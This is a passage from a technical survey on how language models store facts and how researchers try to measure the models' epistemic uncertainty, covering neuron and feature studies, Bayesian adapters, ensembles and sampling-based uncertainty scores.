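Balogh's evidence about the last layer is strong but does not settle the dispute. The model has mostly worked out its answer by that point, and Balogh accepts that MLPs in the middle layers may promote correct answers. In addition, Dai and colleagues worked with BERT, which reads text in both directions, and Balogh leaves open whether the neurons they found there store facts.

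*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) notes that models often hold more facts than they have neurons, so some neurons must serve several facts. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for neurons tied to a relation, such as "is the capital of", instead of to a single fact. Switching off more of these neurons damaged the model's recall of more facts, which suggests the knowledge is spread across them. Some neurons served relations that had little to do with each other, and switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes improved the model's answers about another.

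The most recent evidence again supports the idea that a single neuron can be meaningful, but links it to a person or place instead of a fact. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) gave models varied phrases about each of 200 well-known people and places, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each name. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the names.

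The researchers then multiplied a neuron's activation by −3. When they did this to Barack Obama's neuron, a score for recalling facts about him fell from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. The researchers also replaced names with "X" and artificially activated the corresponding neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, a right answer was among its top five candidates 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated someone else's neuron. They tuned the activation strength for each name, which makes the result look somewhat better than a fixed setting would.

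The same neuron usually responded to misspellings of "Barack Obama", and Yona and colleagues found similar stability for acronyms and for names in other languages. They describe such neurons as access points. Suppressing the Obama neuron blocks recall of many facts about him, but the facts may be stored across later layers. The effects were weaker in the other six models. Every name tested was well known, so the results provide little evidence about obscure people.

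### Different weights, same function

Even if a piece of knowledge could be reliably located in a model's parameters, the location would apply only to that trained model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the neuron linked to Obama is number 10,941 in layer 2. An MLP adds up the contributions of its neurons, so swapping any two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, wouldn't change the output. If the developer retrained the model from different starting values, a neuron with the same function might have any number, or might not exist.

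In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Rügamer (2026) studies how this affects the posterior over the weights of networks with one hidden layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network adds up these results, so the order of the neurons doesn't matter. Five different neurons can be arranged in 5! = 120 orders, all of which compute the same function. No data can favour one order over another, and neither does the prior, which only makes large weights less plausible. With unlimited data, a network of exactly the right size therefore has a posterior spread evenly over the 120 orders.

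A network with more neurons than it needs can also split the work of one neuron between several. Suppose that a function needs one neuron with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 2. For an input of 3, it gives 2 × (2 × 3) = 12. Two neurons can replace it if both weights are 1.2 in one and 1.6 in the other:

1.2 × (1.2 × 3) + 1.6 × (1.6 × 3) = 4.32 + 7.68 = 12

The two versions also give the same output for every other input. They have the same prior probability too, because the prior depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is 8 in both cases. In general, one neuron can produce a share c of the output, with both its weights multiplied by √c, while the other produces the rest, with both weights multiplied by √(1 − c). The example uses c = 0.36, but any value from 0 to 1 works. By Rügamer's formula, every value of c is equally probable in this one-input case, however much data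 there is.

Rügamer confirmed the effect in simulations with up to 16,384 data points. For networks of the right size, the predictions converged on the true function while the overall spread of the weights stayed constant. The spread vanished within a single ordering of the neurons.

Rügamer counts this leftover spread as epistemic uncertainty, which would make it another exception to the definition of epistemic uncertainty as reducible. The entropy formula gives it a value of zero because all the settings produce the same answer. The formula is more useful to someone who wants an answer, but the spread matters to people who work with the weights. In one of Rügamer's experiments, a network learned a series of new tasks, and the spread distorted estimates of which weights were important to keep.

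The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and a particular prior. The swapping argument also applies to the MLPs in a transformer, but deeper networks have further redundancies that Rügamer's theory does not describe.

Kalai's birthday is a different case because the parameter settings that fit the training text give conflicting dates. A single record of the date would favour some of these settings over others, but no record could favour one order of the neurons over another.

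### Features for familiar names

A single trained model can contain signs that it lacks a fact. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these signs with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a hidden state down into a few components from a large dictionary. These components are called features, and many correspond to something a person can name.

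The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names, and picked the features that best separated the two across all four categories. In the smaller model, one "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and one "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". As a check, the researchers tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were more active on these titles and the "known" features were less active.

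They then switched the features on and off in the chat version of the smaller model, using 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. Altering the weights so that the model could not produce this feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a fictional basketball player. Strengthening the "unknown" feature also made the model decline a question about a famous player. It reduced later layers' attention to the name, which the model normally uses to extract facts about it. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

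Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They approximated its MLPs with a more interpretable substitute containing 30 million features, and traced how these features influence one another. In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. Features for known names and known answers suppress this group. Michael Batkin's name activates hardly any of the suppressing features, so the model apologizes and says it cannot find a record of him. Michael Jordan's name activates them, and the model answers "Basketball".

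Interventions supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Several "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model lacked the answer. When the researchers suppressed these "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without intervention, when they asked about Josh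 Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors. This suggests that a familiar name can have the same effect as knowing the answer, so the model may be more likely to invent facts about a moderately famous person than about an unknown one.

In these experiments, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature at about twice the size of the whole hidden state, and Lindsey and colleagues needed strengths far above the features' natural activity. Interventions this strong show that a feature can change the answer, but not that it decides the answer in ordinary use. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, so other mechanisms must be involved. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

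### What a location would be good for

Reliably locating knowledge in a model's weights would help with auditing. Suppose a developer has promised to remove someone's personal data from a model. The model may decline to answer questions about that person and still contain the data, just as the "unknown" feature blocked an answer about a famous basketball player without erasing anything. An auditor who knew which weights had held the data could inspect them directly. With present methods, the auditor would have to try many wordings of a question and could still miss some that reveal the data.

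For editing, knowing what else the same weights do matters at least as much as knowing which weights hold a fact. *Moir* describes factual recall as highly entangled with skills such as coding and mathematics in the same matrices. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models using the same data and the same three unlearning methods. With each method, models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate could lose the targeted knowledge with less damage to the rest. A single edit can also do general damage. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to place China in Antarctica, GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. Edits to Sri Lanka's location and Germany's capital did not cause such damage.

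Familiarity features could help detect ignorance, but the Karpathy case shows that they may respond to a familiar name even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for features that predict, before the model answers, whether its answer will be right. The best one in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, had an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers also use probes, which are classifiers trained on the whole hidden state, for the same purpose.

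If a fact such as Kalai's birthday was never in the training text, finding where the model stores its knowledge will not reveal it. ROME could add a date, but someone would have to look up the birthday first, because the method cannot check whether a date is right. In Hase and colleagues' main experiment, every fact ROME inserted was false.

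## How is uncertainty about the parameters measured, and do the measurements work?

Measuring parameter uncertainty exactly requires the posterior, which nobody can compute for a large language model. Scaling the posterior's probabilities to add up to 1 requires a sum over every possible setting of the parameters. If each of the 8 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 8B could take only two values, the number of settings would have about 2.4 billion digits. Computing each term of the sum would require running the model over the whole training text.

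Assuming that the posterior is a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) does not solve the problem, because a Gaussian has a variance for each parameter and a covariance for each pair of parameters. For 8 billion parameters, that is about 32 quintillion numbers. Researchers therefore use approximations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) lists the main families. Some methods train several models and compare them, and others work out a distribution for a small part of one model.

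### Ensembles and adapters

An ensemble replaces the posterior with a handful of trained models:

1. Train the same model several times from different random seeds.
2. Give every member the same input and average their predictions.
3. Apply the entropy formula with the members in place of the posterior. The mutual information it gives is the ensemble's disagreement.

An ensemble of ten models takes ten times the compute and storage of a single model. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that would mean ten training runs on 15 trillion tokens each. Most work on language models therefore keeps the original weights fixed and measures uncertainty only in what later training adds.

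The usual tool is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so the two together hold 65,536. Developers fine-tune a model by training only these added matrices, called an adapter. Adapters are small enough that it is practical to train an ensemble of ten, or to compute an approximate posterior over the weights of one.

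Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, places a Gaussian around the weights of one trained adapter. The Gaussian's width depends on the curvature, meaning how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the weights move away from their trained values. For a single weight, the variance is 1 divided by the curvature, so a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. The exact curvature for an adapter with 4.5 million weights would take about 10 trillion numbers, and *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls computing it intractable. Laplace-LoRA instead approximates each layer's curvature with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. According to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), even these take so much memory that the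 method has to compress them further, and it also needs a backward pass through the model at test time.

Variational methods learn the width of the distribution during fine-tuning. In BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation), every entry of A has a mean and a variance. Each training step draws a random A from this distribution, then adjusts the means and variances to better predict the training answers, with a penalty that grows as the distribution moves away from the prior. At test time, the program draws ten versions of A and averages the model's predictions across them.

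Newer versions differ mainly in where they put the randomness. ScalaBL adds it to one short list of numbers per matrix, whose length equals the rank, and *BaLoRA* (2026) varies the amount of noise with the input. Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) searches for the largest amount of noise that a finished adapter can take while its performance on a reference dataset stays within a chosen tolerance. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents DALorRA, which learns the probability that each of the adapter's eight components should be switched on. DALorRA adds 520 trainable numbers to an adapter of 4.47 million, compared with 2.13 million for BLoB.

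Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on sets of questions with fixed answer options and measured expected calibration error, in percentage points. Lower is better:

| Method | WinoGrande (small) | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 17.02 | 16.35 | 9.77 | 8.69 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 14.72 | 13.45 | 8.17 | 7.35 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 4.18 | 9.26 | 8.93 | 1.93 |
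| BLoB | 8.84 | 5.87 | 3.35 | 2.46 |
| TFB | 8.23 | 6.19 | 4.51 | 3.80 |
| DALorRA | 7.81 | 5.60 | 3.12 | 1.82 |

Accuracy differed much less. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it ranged from 79.95% for Laplace-LoRA to 82.55% for the ensemble. The ensemble was therefore the most accurate on that set, but it removed little of the overconfidence. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another variant, which in the best case reduced calibration error by 84% on models of 7 to 30 billion parameters. Training it took about 1.2 times the resources of ordinary LoRA.

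Most of the extra computing time is spent when the model is in use, because ten draws require ten runs. Evaluation on WinoGrande took 104 seconds with ordinary LoRA, 810 with DALorRA and 1,058 with BLoB.

### What better calibration proves

Temperature scaling, a much simpler correction, can make an ordinary adapter nearly as well calibrated as a Bayesian one. It divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. The analyst picks the number that gives the best probabilities on a separate set of labelled questions. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on OpenBookQA and found temperature scaling very competitive with BLoB and TFB at every model size.

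Low calibration error is weak evidence that a method has measured parameter uncertainty. Temperature scaling can reduce calibration error, yet it contains no information about which parameter settings the data supports. It makes all of a model's answers less confident or all of them more confident, and on questions with two options it cannot change which answers rank as more certain. Zhang and colleagues replaced DALorRA's ten random draws with a single run that used the average setting of its switches, and calibration remained competitive. A single run has no disagreement to measure, so at least part of the calibration gain must come from how DALorRA trains the adapter.

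The usual test questions also leave an adapter with little to learn. Samplawski and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On a new task, working out the output of a diagram of logic gates, it raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on WinoGrande training sets of increasing size, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores on the small sets, but the scores of all methods converged as the data grew. We would expect this if the methods capture something about parameter uncertainty, since a larger dataset leaves less of it, but any technique that limits overfitting would show the same pattern.

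Active learning is a more direct test because it uses the disagreement to choose training examples. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled examples of a task that requires matching a plotted curve to its equation. In each round they retrained the adapter and added the ten examples with the highest scores. The Bayesian methods scored examples by mutual information and the ordinary adapters by plain entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA ended with better probabilities, and ScalaBL, which some of the same researchers had developed, did especially well. However, the comparison changes both how the system chooses examples and how it learns from them. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL benefits from restricting what the adapter can learn from a small dataset.

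These posteriors describe uncertainty only about the adapter. They are based on the fine-tuning data, and every draw uses the same frozen weights from pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text). If pretraining did not teach the model Adam Kalai's birthday, the science questions used for fine-tuning provide no evidence about it. Random changes to the adapter may make the model produce different dates, but how much the dates vary depends on how much noise the method adds.

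### Small models that stand in for a large one

Some systems already save time with speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes several tokens and the large "target" model checks them in one pass. In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026) use disagreement among such draft models to estimate the target's epistemic uncertainty.

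The estimate for the next token has two parts:

estimate = disagreement among the drafts + distance between the drafts' average and the target's average

The disagreement term is calculated as it is for an ensemble. The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the target's average prediction gives two tokens 50% each. If one draft gives the first token 90% and another gives it 10%, their average matches the target's, so the disagreement is 0.531 bits and the distance is zero. If both drafts give it 90%, the disagreement is zero and the distance is 0.531 bits.

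In the second case, if every plausible version of the target gives the two tokens 50% each, the target has no epistemic uncertainty, but the estimate is still 0.531 bits because the two small draft models imitate the target badly. The formula holds only if the drafts can represent the target's posterior, and drafts with less capacity may fail to do so for reasons unrelated to the target's epistemic uncertainty.

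Park and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target and six draft models based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The target wrote four answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the drafts trained on separate portions of these answers to keep them from becoming alike. Another model learned to imitate the target's average prediction. The researchers treated the disagreement among three copies of the target, with random noise added to their weights, as the true uncertainty to match.

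The trained drafts came fairly close to this standard. The root-mean-square error of their estimates was 0.204, compared with 0.327 for untrained drafts and 0.303 for the better of two established ways of training one model to imitate another. Training also raised the rank correlation with the standard from 0.878 to 0.917. But the better estimates did not help detect wrong answers. The AUC was 0.784 with trained drafts, 0.785 with untrained ones and 0.782 with TokUR, a method that perturbs the 8-billion-parameter model itself. Training did reduce calibration error, from 7.6 to 5.8 points.

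The saving in compute is also smaller once every pass is counted. Park and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter version uses 0.75 times as much compute as TokUR in one comparison and 1.08 times as much in another. The lower figure counts only the six drafts, which total 18 billion parameters against 24 billion for TokUR's three passes. The higher figure adds one pass through an 8-billion-parameter model. With 1-billion-parameter drafts, the total including that pass falls to 0.58 times TokUR's, with an AUC of 0.778.

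The main doubt is whether disagreement among three noisy copies of one finished model is a good standard for measuring uncertainty. The copies are not samples from a posterior, and the amount they disagree depends on the chosen noise level. The experiment shows that small models can reproduce this disagreement with little compute, but not that the disagreement is larger where the target model lacks knowledge.

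### Sampling one model repeatedly

Many users have no access to a model's weights, but they can still ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out that the settings for generating text also affect this agreement, so agreement does not cleanly separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. For example, a higher sampling temperature makes answers more varied without changing what the model has learned.

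Semantic entropy is the best-known score of this kind. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023 to deal with answers that differ in wording but not in meaning, and it takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, commonly ten.
2. Group answers with the same meaning, using a second model that judges whether one sentence follows from another.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, treating each group's share of the answers as its probability.

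If seven of ten answers mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille, the semantic entropy is about 1.16 bits, regardless of how each answer is worded. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, so each answer forms its own group and the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is high, as it should be when a model is guessing.

If DeepSeek-V3 had answered 3 July all three times, the score would be zero and the date would still be wrong. The method measures how much one model's answers vary, so it can't detect a mistake the model repeats every time. The model's parameters also stay the same across samples, so the samples contain no direct evidence of what other plausible parameter values would produce.

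Comparing samples is useful within these limits. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 uncertainty methods on five models, using trivia questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. Two methods that score how similar the sampled answers are to each other did best overall. Both work without extra training or access to the weights, whereas most of the Bayesian and ensemble methods in the survey need the weights, and some of those also need extra training.

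### Asking different models

A model's repeated mistake can come to light when other models answer differently. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, a paper at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, uses this idea to add an epistemic term to repeated sampling. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the same approach at length. The calculation needs only the text of the answers and a measure of how similar two answers are, from 0 to 1:

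- **Within-model uncertainty** is 1 minus the average similarity among one model's own answers.
- **Total uncertainty** is 1 minus the average similarity between that model's answers and those of a group of comparable models.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** is the total minus the within-model part.

Suppose a model answers "3 July" every time. Its answers have a similarity of 1 with each other but an average similarity of 0.2 with other models' answers. The within-model uncertainty is zero, so repeated sampling alone would not detect any uncertainty. The total uncertainty is 0.8, all of it epistemic.

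Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarization. For a fair comparison, both scores used ten answers, with two from each of the five models for the total and ten from one model for the within-model score. On average across the five models, the total predicted errors better than the within-model score in every task. The AUC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, where questions require several facts, and by 0.13 on translation from German. With larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

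The gain was largest where the researchers had expected it, among the answers that a model gave most consistently. In the most consistent 5%, the epistemic term was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. But the term was often a poor guide on its own. When the researchers discarded the most uncertain fifth of the answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy on the rest was 61.8% using the epistemic term, 69.0% using within-model uncertainty and 70.2% using total uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy was slightly lower using total uncertainty (73.0%) than using within-model uncertainty (75.0%).

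The epistemic term worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. If the models have different strengths, one that answers correctly may get a high uncertainty score just because the others are wrong. Summaries can also score too high, because several good ones can differ from one another. Scores that are too low are harder to notice. They occur when all the models have learned the same error, such as a widely copied false birthday, and therefore agree.

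The term measures doubt about which model to rely on. The five models differ in design, training text and later adjustments as well as in their weights, so their disagreement reflects more than parameter uncertainty, which concerns the possible weights of a single model trained on one body of data.

### Separating an ambiguous question from missing knowledge

Asking other models does not reveal whether a question has several valid readings. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, which appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in 2026, deal with ambiguity by clarifying the question first. Their example is "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could refer to a team or a player. Their method, Spectral Uncertainty, works as follows:

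1. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question.
2. The model under study answers each version several times.
3. Another model turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a formula gives each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1.
4. The program puts the similarities in a table, divides them by the number of answers and calculates the table's eigenvalues. These are non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and their entropy is the total uncertainty.
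5. The same calculation for each clarified version separately, averaged over the versions, gives the part that the method calls epistemic. The remainder is the aleatoric part.

Suppose the model always answers "the New York Yankees" to the version about teams and "Yogi Berra" to the version about players. The answers don't vary within either version, so the epistemic part is zero. If the two answers have a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, and the aleatoric part is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.6, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, and the aleatoric part falls to 0.72 bits. Semantic entropy doesn't reflect partial similarity, because two answers either belong to the same group or do not.

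Walha and colleagues tested the method on Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and LLaMA 4 Maverick. On AmbigInst, a set of instructions, the aleatoric part of the uncertainty separated ambiguous from clear cases with an AUC of about 0.86 for both models, compared with 0.61 and 0.56 for semantic entropy. On real questions from AmbigQA, the method's AUCs were lower, at 0.69 and 0.60. Total uncertainty predicted Phi-4's errors on TriviaQA with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for semantic entropy, but another method did slightly better on Natural Questions. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it uses ten answers for each of up to ten clarified versions of a question, while semantic entropy used ten answers in total.

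Their main experiments do not test the epistemic part by itself, and its name is misleading here. It measures how much one model's answers vary once the question is clear. The standard split of the entropy counts variation under a single parameter setting as aleatoric, so the two methods label the same quantity differently. The epistemic label often makes sense, since a model that gives many answers to a clear question probably does not know the right one. But the score still comes from one fixed set of parameters. A model that answers 3 July to every version of the question about Kalai has an epistemic score of zero.

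### When disagreement loses touch with the truth

Ensembles avoid this limitation because their members have different parameters. Young argues that disagreement among the members can still be unrelated to the true epistemic uncertainty, and proves it in two settings.

The first proof uses the two-region problem again, in the version with 10% noise. All the data comes from region 0, so the epistemic uncertainty about a label in region 1 stays at 0.368 nats. In an ensemble that represented the posterior correctly, half the members would give the label 1 a probability of 0.9 and half would give it 0.1, so their disagreement would equal the true value.

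Ordinary training does not produce this split. When training covers many problems of this kind, the members of the ensemble all approach the best single prediction, 0.5, as they learn the task, and their disagreement disappears. In Young's experiment, repeated ten times with ensembles of eight small networks, the average disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value remained 0.368.

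Something similar could happen in language models. If the pretraining text never gives a person's birthday, good training could lead every member of an ensemble to assign the same probability to every day of the year. This is an inference from a small example, because the theorem assumes that the network can represent the best prediction and that training reaches it, and either assumption may fail for a language model.

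The second proof concerns models with more parameters than data points, where many settings fit the data perfectly. For example, a model might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and have a single training example, in which x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the right answer is 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 but never changes w₂, because w₂ has no effect on this example. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, each member of the ensemble therefore predicts its own starting value of w₂. The variance of the predictions is 0.01 if the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1 if they have a standard deviation of 1. The developer's choice of starting scale determines the result, even though the data are the same in both cases.

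Young proves this in general for linear regression without noise. The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct posterior variance, where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and τ is the standard deviation of the prior. If α is ten times τ, the variance is a hundred times too large. In a simulation with 60 parameters and 20 data points, ensembles of 256 members matched the predicted variance with a median error of 1.9%. Young considers this setting the closer of the two to a typical ensemble, whose members all train on one fixed dataset.

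### Starting from the prior

Setting α equal to τ fixes this, because the ratio in the formula is then 1 and the ensemble's variance is exactly right. In the example with two weights, the data contain no information about w₂, so its posterior is the same as its prior, and starting values drawn from the prior are samples from the posterior. Young attributes the general idea to 2018 work on reinforcement learning by Osband and colleagues, which showed that ensembles can represent a posterior if their starting values come from the prior and the training procedure keeps them anchored to those values.

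This reply defends ensembles in principle, and Young does not dispute it, but someone still has to choose the prior. An expert may have a good idea of the plausible range for a quantity with a physical meaning, but nobody has a comparable basis for deciding how large an individual weight in a transformer should be. Young also notes that the usual ensembles do not start from a prior at all.

The adapter methods have a version of the same problem, because the number of bits of "epistemic uncertainty" they produce depends partly on a person's choice. BLoB and ScalaBL use explicit priors, but these are convenient defaults, such as BLoB's standard Gaussian. With TFB, the spread of the weights depends on how much performance loss the user tolerates. In the draft-model experiment, it depends on the noise the researchers added to the target.

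### Is it enough to rank errors?

For some purposes, only the ranking of inputs matters, not the number of bits. For example, a company may want a person to check the least reliable 20% of a chatbot's answers. In Young's second result, changing the starting scale multiplies the variance for every input by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The collapse in the first result is more serious for ranking, because when every score is almost zero, there is little difference to rank by. Practical ensembles lie somewhere between the two settings.

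Ranking errors well is not evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty. Park and colleagues' untrained drafts ranked errors as well as the trained ones, although they estimated the target's uncertainty much less accurately. Many properties of a question could produce such a result. Long mathematics problems, for example, give a model more chances to make mistakes and may also cause more disagreement, whether or not the model lacks knowledge.

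The difference matters when the next step depends on why an answer is likely to be wrong. A chatbot can use a score that ranks errors well to decide when to hold back an answer, but not to decide whether to ask what the user meant, search for a missing fact or redo the calculation. A developer deciding where to collect more data has the same problem, and in Young's construction would see almost no disagreement exactly where one new label would be most valuable.

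### The gap at full scale

None of these experiments measures a posterior over the weights that a large language model acquires in pretraining. The adapter methods keep those weights fixed, Park and colleagues add noise to one finished model, and Young's networks are tiny. A model would have to learn Kalai's birthday, and most other facts people ask chatbots about, in pretraining. So it has yet to be shown that disagreement in any of these forms is greater when the pretraining text gives less support for an answer.

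The models that Hamidieh and colleagues compared were pretrained separately, but each developer also selected its own training text. When two models give different birthdays for the same person, the date may be unclear from both models' training text, or one developer may have collected a page that the other missed. Researchers cannot tell which is the case from the answers alone.

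## How does training data determine what a model knows?

Models often fail on facts that were in their training text, so finding Adam Kalai's birthday there would not prove that a model can produce it. A model can also answer correctly when the answer was not in its training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, contrast arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, with systematic ones, such as 572 < 120,523. A model that has learned to compare numbers will get that comparison right even if it never appeared in training. Birthdays are arbitrary, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday usually has to guess it.

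Checking whether a fact appeared in the training data would therefore help most with arbitrary facts, though the user would also want to know how often the fact appeared and in what form.

### How often a fact appears

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied models whose training text is public. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the trivia questions that had about ten such documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

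Questions about rare facts could simply be harder, so the researchers also tested whether the number of relevant documents caused the difference in accuracy. They picked a sample of questions, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of the dataset) and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. This model did much worse than one trained on the full dataset on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had originally had few.

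The counts are rough. When the researchers read 300 of the documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. They also discarded questions with no matching documents, attributing the lack of matches to counting errors, so the study provides little evidence about facts that are absent from the training data.

Collecting more web text may not help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five datasets and found that the number of documents relevant to each question was highly correlated between them, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that is rare in one dataset is usually rare in the others, so different developers' models may well lack the same facts.

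More recent work adds the size of the model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked the titles, authors, years and other details against bibliographic databases. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants estimated from the data. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and 74% to 94% within single model families, although some families had only three members. In a simpler straight-line fit, ten times as many works on a topic raised quality by about 0.08. Among the Llama models, ten times as many parameters raised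 it by about 0.22.

S comes from a public catalogue rather than the training text, so it only approximates how often a topic appeared in training. But users can look it up, which lets them judge how widely a subject has been written about even when they cannot check whether a particular text was in the training data.

How often a subject is mentioned also affects what a model does with new information in the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt contradicts a known fact, for instance by giving London as the capital of Poland. Across 31 models, the tendency to favour the memorized answer over the one in the prompt was generally stronger in larger models and for more frequently mentioned subjects, though model families differed considerably. Giving a model an up-to-date document may therefore work least well for the best-known subjects.

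### Gaining and losing a fact during training

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) tracks how models learn individual facts. The researchers continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, a model with public training data, and mixed in invented passages, such as an account of the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, some ten times verbatim and some ten times reworded, with 100 training steps between appearances. After each step, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to phrases such as "Zorgon's leadership" in sentences about the passage.

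The probability the model gave a fact jumped each time the fact appeared in training, then sank while the model trained on other text. Each doubling of the number of steps since the last appearance removed about the same share of the gain in log probability. The model therefore retains a fact only if new appearances raise its probability faster than forgetting lowers it. Identical copies of a passage produced larger jumps than reworded versions, but the model also forgot them faster, and by the end of the experiment the two had similar effects.

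A version of OLMo that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each appearance of a fact than one that had trained on 170 billion, but a model with 7 billion parameters gained more than one with 1 billion. Chang and colleagues hypothesize that a model will never learn a fact, however long it trains, if the interval between appearances is longer than a certain limit, which they call the learnability threshold. They estimated this limit by extending the forgetting curves to zero, and they expect it to vary between types of fact.

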